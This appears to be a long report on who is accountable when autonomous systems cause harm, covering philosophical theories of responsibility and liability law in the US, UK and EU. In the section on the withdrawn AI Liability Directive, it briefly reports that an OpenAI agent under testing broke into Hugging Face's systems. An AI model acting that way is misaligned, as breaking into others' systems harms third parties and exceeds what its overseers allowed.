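Another argument that people keep control locates it in the decision to switch the machine on. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. The person neither ordered the change nor foresaw it, and Calderonio admits that holding that person entirely responsible may be too much. But he does not think the robots decided anything either, because they could not refuse to start. A program has to run when it receives its input, unlike a person, who can stay in bed when the alarm clock rings. Even a program told to refuse some commands at random would still be carrying out its programmers' instructions.

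Calderonio then turns to a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The commander could have prevented the death by leaving the weapon switched off, and he knew that a weapon acting by itself might make mistakes. Calderonio concludes that the commander had enough control and foresight to deserve blame.

Many people deserve no blame for harm that would not have happened without them. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives the example of someone who starts a cricket match in which the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. The fielder would have been safe without the match, but the organiser is not responsible for the injury. People can also know that something might go wrong without being able to predict what will.

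On the hospital ward, the person who presses start may well be a nurse who has to attach a sensor to every new patient. She cannot refuse without breaking the hospital's rules, and she knows only that alarms sometimes fail. The argument fits the commander and the hospital director who bought the alarm better, because both had a real choice and could have asked about the risks first. Their control came from those alternatives and that information, which the nurse did not have. Calderonio claims only that the argument may narrow the responsibility gap, not that it closes it.

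### Delegating to a machine

Porter's own theory explains why some people who set a machine to work are responsible for what it does, while the organiser of a cricket match is not responsible for the injury. It starts from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may have little control when she hits a child but is responsible because she gave up that control by drinking and then driving. People who delegate a decision to a machine also give up control knowingly. The machine takes a person's place and acts with the authority of the people who delegated to it, whereas nobody in the cricket match was acting in the organiser's place.

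Porter divides the decision to delegate into three levels. Engineers set the limits of the machine's behaviour, regulators approve it, and a user or an organisation puts it into use. She calls them all principals, and considers any harm the machine directly causes *attributable* to them, whether or not they foresaw it. This means that they are open to moral appraisal and should have to justify their part in the decision, but not necessarily that they are to blame.

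For the missed alarm, this gives a shorter list than Floridi's. The vendor's engineers, the regulator and the hospital's managers are principals. The nurse probably isn't, because the managers decided to replace half her checks with the alarm. Porter leaves out a research scientist whose discovery ends up in someone else's system. By the same reasoning, she could leave out a data supplier that only sold its records, but not one that chose them for this alarm.

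Porter thinks principals deserve blame if they were negligent, if they ignored values such as fairness when they assessed the risk, or if their purpose did not justify the risk. The test of purpose is very strict. In her example, a self-driving car is taking a woman, Jacinta, to the supermarket when shadows from trees delay its sensors and it hits a child. Even if Jacinta, the engineers and the regulators all took proper care, Jacinta is blameworthy under Porter's test if she was using the car merely for convenience. A hospital that carefully installed its alarm to save lives could escape blame for an unforeseen death, but it might not if its only aim was to save money on nurses.

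The claim about attributability is the stronger half of the theory, because it requires principals to justify a decision they really made, whether or not they had control at the moment of the harm. The claim about blame is harder to accept. People who drive themselves to the supermarket also put children at risk for convenience, and few of us would blame them for a collision they could not have avoided. If the car drives more safely than Jacinta does, she reduced the risk by using it. Porter thinks the risk is different in kind, because a machine does the harm and no person is in direct control. That is a reason to be careful about allowing such cars on the road, but a poor reason to blame Jacinta more than an ordinary driver.

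Calderonio's objection to a similar theory would also apply to Porter's. He argues that pressing a start button only activates a machine, while delegation normally requires someone who can accept the task and take on responsibility for it. A program can do neither. Porter agrees that today's machines cannot bear responsibility. She still calls the relation delegation, because the machine does a job for which a person would have to make decisions, and its instructions do not fully determine how it does so. The objection does little to weaken Porter's theory in any case, because if a machine cannot take on any responsibility, all of it stays with the people who put the machine to work.

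### Making people answer so that they gain control

Holding people accountable for what they can't yet control might be useful even where it is unfair, because people who expect to answer for a harm have a reason to find ways to prevent it. Floridi relies on this incentive for every contributor, and Grote and colleagues rely on it for developers and senior managers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the converse point that the more people have a legitimate excuse to avoid blame, the less reason they have to be careful.

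For a company that considers only its own costs, the argument comes down to a comparison. It will pay for more control if

cost of gaining control < number of harms prevented × cost of each harm to the company

Suppose the vendor could test its alarm on patients taking steroids and correct it for $300,000, preventing 20 missed cases. If the vendor expects to pay $100,000 for each missed case, it will do this work to save $2 million. Now suppose the contract makes the hospital pay instead. The vendor gains nothing by testing. The hospital would save $2 million if the alarm were corrected, but it cannot alter the model, and developing its own alarm would cost $5 million. It therefore pays the claims or buys insurance. Holding the hospital accountable changes who pays, but the alarm continues to miss the same patients.

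The hospital could offer the vendor $300,000 to do the work, and both might be better off. Grote and colleagues hope negotiation will produce this kind of joint gain. But the hospital would have to know that the alarm had a problem with steroids, and before the first death only the vendor was well placed to find out.

Nothing the nurse can reasonably do would improve the alarm. If she expects to be blamed for its failures, she can only protect herself. She might check patients on steroids every hour and neglect the others, or spend more of her shift writing notes to prove she followed the rules. She might also stop reporting near misses, which would leave the hospital with less control than before. An inquiry in which she could explain what happened without the threat of punishment would probably help the next patient more than blaming her would.

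The size of the penalty matters too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a rich company can easily afford a fine or compensation, and that liability does not cover risky conduct that causes no provable harm. They suggest that public blame and political pressure are sometimes more effective. Timing is just as important, because accountability can create control only if people know about it early enough to act. A data supplier that first hears of the alarm after a patient has died can at best improve its next set of records.

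The incentive therefore works on people who can reasonably gain control, know in advance that they will be held accountable, and can't pass the consequences to someone else. The vendor meets these conditions unless its contract lets it avoid the consequences. The hospital's managers meet them for the alarm's trial and the schedule of checks, but hardly for the model itself.

Santoni de Sio and another philosopher, Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed a way to arrange this in advance in their 2018 theory of "meaningful human control". One of their conditions, *tracing*, requires that for each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use adequately understands its capabilities and limits. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for what the system does, and be able to do what her role requires. The hospital's alarm does not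 meet this condition, because nobody knew how it performed on patients taking steroids.

To meet the condition, the hospital could appoint a doctor to test the alarm on its own patients' records and give her the authority to switch it off. She would also need the vendor's test results and time away from her patients. Without these, appointing her would give the hospital another person to blame without making the alarm any safer.

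## How courts and legislatures assign accountability

A judge deciding who should pay for the missed alarm could ask whether somebody was careless (negligence), whether the alarm was defective (product liability), or whether a rule made a particular party liable whatever it did (strict liability). These grounds differ in how much control the liable party must have had.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

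*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom one owed that care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. For the vendor that could have prevented 20 missed cases with $300,000 of work, the expected loss is $20 million if each case costs a patient's family $1 million. The vendor was therefore negligent, even if its contracts make the hospital pay the claims, because Hand's formula counts the victims' losses and not just the company's own.

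Negligence requires some control. The defendant must have been able to foresee the risk and do something about it, even if she could not have been certain of preventing the harm. Courts consider what she should have found out as well as what she knew. This makes negligence the nearest legal equivalent of Grote's rule, at least if the rule includes control that someone could reasonably have obtained. The match isn't perfect, because English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, which a learner usually cannot meet.

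*Strict liability* does not depend on carelessness. In English law, the keeper of a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, with few exceptions, however good the cage was. An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Both are liable whether or not they had control over the harm, although both chose to take on the risk. Unlike Floridi's default, strict liability usually falls on one party, who can insure against the loss.

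*Product liability* is strict in the sense that the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains. But liability can still depend on what the manufacturer could control. In many US states, a claimant who alleges a design defect has to show that there was a reasonable alternative design, which means that the manufacturer could have used it. In most of Europe, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for learned components, whose faults are often discovered only in use.

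### The Uber death in Tempe

Criminal courts generally require more than ordinary carelessness to convict, and they try only the people prosecutors charge. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but had not determined that she was heading into its path, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023). At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in that time. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking down.

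Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She also had to pay restitution. Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) quotes a statement by the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, that safety must be a driver's first priority "regardless of whatever technology might be available".

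Uber faced no criminal charge. Yet federal investigators criticised its safety culture and found that it had not designed the system to predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It settled privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter, so it never had to defend these decisions at trial.

Some penalty for Vasquez is consistent with Grote's rule. Investigators found that she could have avoided the crash by watching the road, and looking away was her own choice, even if monitoring for hours makes that choice more likely. The problem is that no court asked Uber to explain itself, although the company controlled what the system could recognise, how many people watched it and whether anyone checked that they were watching.

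### Benavides v. Tesla

In a civil case, the victims choose whom to sue and can demand a company's records. Both powers mattered after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped and drove through an intersection at 62 miles per hour, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

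In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) records. The jurors put the victims' losses at $129 million, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million*. In Florida each party normally owes only its own percentage, so Tesla's part was

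0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge had instructed them to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger, the degree of its misconduct and its wealth, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla was then worth about a trillion dollars, so the punitive award was about 0.02 per cent of its value.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads outside its designed operating envelope and had done too little to make sure they were paying attention. Tesla replied that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator and had accepted responsibility from the first day. The jury's percentages describe fault, so they are not comparable with Douer and Meyer's shares of causal responsibility. The jury gave the driver the larger share, which fits Awad's finding that people blame the human more when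 both human and machine make mistakes. That also seems a fair reflection of the control each had, since McGee could have looked up or braked, while only Tesla could have stopped Autopilot from working on that road.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. Business groups also objected to what they saw as a new duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). If judges accepted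 that objection in full, a manufacturer could escape liability for leaving out a safeguard as long as its competitors left it out too. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

### The person in the seat in Britain

McGee was legally the driver throughout. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for cars whose occupants stop being answerable for the driving. Under Part 1, a car passes the self-driving test only if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally", in a particular location and set of circumstances. Someone who sits in position to control an authorised car while its self-driving feature is in control is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2, a user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives.

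A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving instead. If nobody needs to be in a position to drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the car, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes. The user-in-charge keeps the duties she can still carry out, such as paying tolls and not leaving the car parked illegally. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the equipment to make the feature work where it is not authorised. She keeps her immunity if regulators withdraw the authorisation and she could not reasonably have known.

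The handover from car to user is the difficult moment. The car can issue a "transition demand", and when the transition period ends, the user is answerable for the driving again. If she takes over just after the car has pulled into the wrong lane, she is still not answerable for the consequences of that mistake unless her own driving from then on falls below that of a careful and competent driver. Accountability therefore moves with control almost second by second, and no other rule discussed here comes closer to Grote's. But Endsley and Kiris found that people who take over from automation are slow to understand the situation, so the rule is fair only if the transition period gives them enough time.

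A user who claims immunity also has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. This resembles Floridi's reversed burden of proof and has the same drawback, which is that the company will normally hold the data she needs as proof. The victim's compensation doesn't depend on whether the user is immune. Under an earlier British law from 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim of a crash that the car caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

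The sections on immunity did not take effect when the Act became law. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### When a driverless car breaks the law in California

Robotaxis have no driver for police to ticket. California's legislature addressed this in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" identifying the violation, time, place and number plate. The manufacturer must normally pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it.

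Critics cited by the trucking magazine Land Line pointed out that the law does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice, or to one that fails to report it. The DMV has since answered part of this. It investigates each notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the department can also limit a fleet's size, location and speed, and the weather in which it operates. The regulator can therefore impose operating limits that a company has failed to set for itself.

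On 11 November 2026, the California DMV banned the driverless cars of Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, from all the state's freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on one freeway, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. Waymo can return to the freeways once it shows that its cars detect and respond properly to such situations.

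There had been no injuries, and nobody had to prove negligence. Waymo, which controls the software, has to explain itself to a forum that can reject its explanation, and the consequences last until the software improves. This meets Bovens's full definition of accountability, and it puts pressure on Waymo that a fine might not.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

These road rules work partly because one company usually designs the driving system and keeps it running. In other industries, the developer and the user are often separate organisations. The EU's AI Act gives most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to the *provider*, which develops the system or puts its name on it. It gives other duties to the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. In the missed-alarm example, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

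The provider has to make oversight possible. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's online edition, the people overseeing a system must be able to

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

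This covers transparency and influence well and predictability to some extent. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, stop using it if it seems dangerous, and tell the provider. It must ensure that input data are suitable, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over them, which clearly ties accountability to control, as Grote and colleagues recommend.

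Article 25 deals with supply chains. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. Since an amendment of July 2026, the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will provide. This is roughly the negotiation that Grote and colleagues recommend, but here companies can be fined if it doesn't happen.

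None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that buys a sepsis alarm in 2027 could therefore use it for years without these protections, even if the model is never updated as the patient population changes.

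### Overseers without power

Critics object that these rules may make an overseer answerable for a system without giving them any real power over it. The policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. The requirement may also make a flawed system look acceptable. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly criticized people who treat oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

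The AI Act places its duties on the provider and deployer, so it does not punish an overseer for missing an error. But it requires the hospital to name overseers who are competent, trained and authorised to intervene. After an accident, an employer or a claimant's lawyer could use that wording to argue that the nurse should have prevented it. The radiologists who assessed bone age also met that description, but they could not tell whether the tool was right.

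A provider can warn overseers about automation bias, but a warning does not restore their attention. Mackworth's volunteers missed signals even though watching was their only task. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for this bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. A deployer can change workloads and shift lengths, which directly affect attention, while the provider controls the display and how often the system is wrong.

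California's rules have the same weakness. A manufacturer must test its cars with a safety driver for 50,000 miles before testing them without one. The driver must monitor the car and be able to take over immediately, which was Vasquez's job. Once the cars are driverless, the manufacturer must have a remote operator who answers emergency calls within 30 seconds and has "situational awareness" of all its cars on public roads. One person could not follow hundreds of cars in any detail, but the legislature put this duty on the manufacturer, which can hire more operators.

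Italy has gone further than the AI Act. Since 30 September 2026, it has been a crime there to omit mandatory safety or human oversight measures for high-risk AI if the omission endangers life or safety, as Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* explains. Companies can be liable too. Prosecutors should use the offence against managers who fail to provide proper oversight, not against the overseer. Legislators could reduce the risk of overseers being prosecuted by requiring deployers to show that oversight works, for example by inserting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch. If they catch few, the deployer should be held accountable for the errors they miss.

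### Software as a product

The AI Act does not provide compensation for injuries. Victims in the EU will rely mainly on national negligence law and on the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. National governments must write the new directive into their own law. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports uneven progress, with Germany well advanced and Spain at an early stage.

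The directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and treats an AI provider as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider its ability to keep learning after sale, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market becomes the manufacturer.

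The largest change for learned components is how the rules treat updates. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that a defect had probably arisen after sale. Now a product remains in the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The manufacturer cannot use the old defence if the defect comes from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. If a sepsis alarm starts missing cases because the hospital's patients have changed, the vendor can retrain it, and a court could hold the vendor liable for not doing so.

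That is a sensible version of the rule that accountability should follow control, because it includes control that the manufacturer has but doesn't use. But a vendor that can influence the alarm may still lack the data it needs on the hospital's current patients. The AI Act will require deployers to monitor systems and report problems, which would help, but for medical devices that duty starts only in August 2028.

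The directive also helps claimants who lack information. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. This version of Floridi's reversed burden of proof seems fair because the burden falls on the party with the records.

Under the directive, several companies may be liable for the same damage, and each can then owe the victim the full amount. The one that pays can try to recover part of it from the others. This is much closer to Floridi's full responsibility for every contributor than the Florida rule is. If Florida had applied it in *Benavides*, the plaintiffs could have sought the whole $129 million from Tesla instead of a third. But the directive covers far fewer parties than Floridi does. It applies to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, so a nurse could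 not be liable, and neither could the hospital if it only used the alarm.

UK law has not changed, but in October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products there too. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. This would have helped people who could show that a hospital or vendor had breached a duty of care but could not trace the effect of that breach through a neural network. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

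The withdrawal matters most for harms that product liability does not cover. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim under the revised directive. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the victim was a company and the agent was being tested, not sold. Such a victim in Europe would probably have to prove fault under national law, without the help of an EU presumption. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing, have renewed the debate about liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Green member's argument that dangerous products are not considered innovative, and members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over whether to bring the rules back.

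Italy has already introduced a rebuttable presumption of causation, powers to obtain evidence, and a right to claim directly from a defendant's insurer, in the same decree that created its new criminal offence.

### Duties on developers in the United States

American legislators have mostly required AI developers to report on themselves. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

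These laws fit Grote's rule, because a developer has full control over whether it publishes a framework or reports an incident. They mainly increase visibility, and a developer could comply fully and still release a model whose behaviour it cannot predict. They do not compensate accident victims, and the maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

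According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go much further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Both the Act and Floridi's default rule out lack of intention as an excuse, but the Act would single out the developer, who can test a model, restrict it or decide not to release it. The developer may still be unable to predict what the model will do, and it has little control over customers who give the model dangerous tools or permissions. Legislators would have to decide whether those customers should share the liability. If the developer pays for everything, a customer who could prevent harm by withholding a password has less reason to do so.
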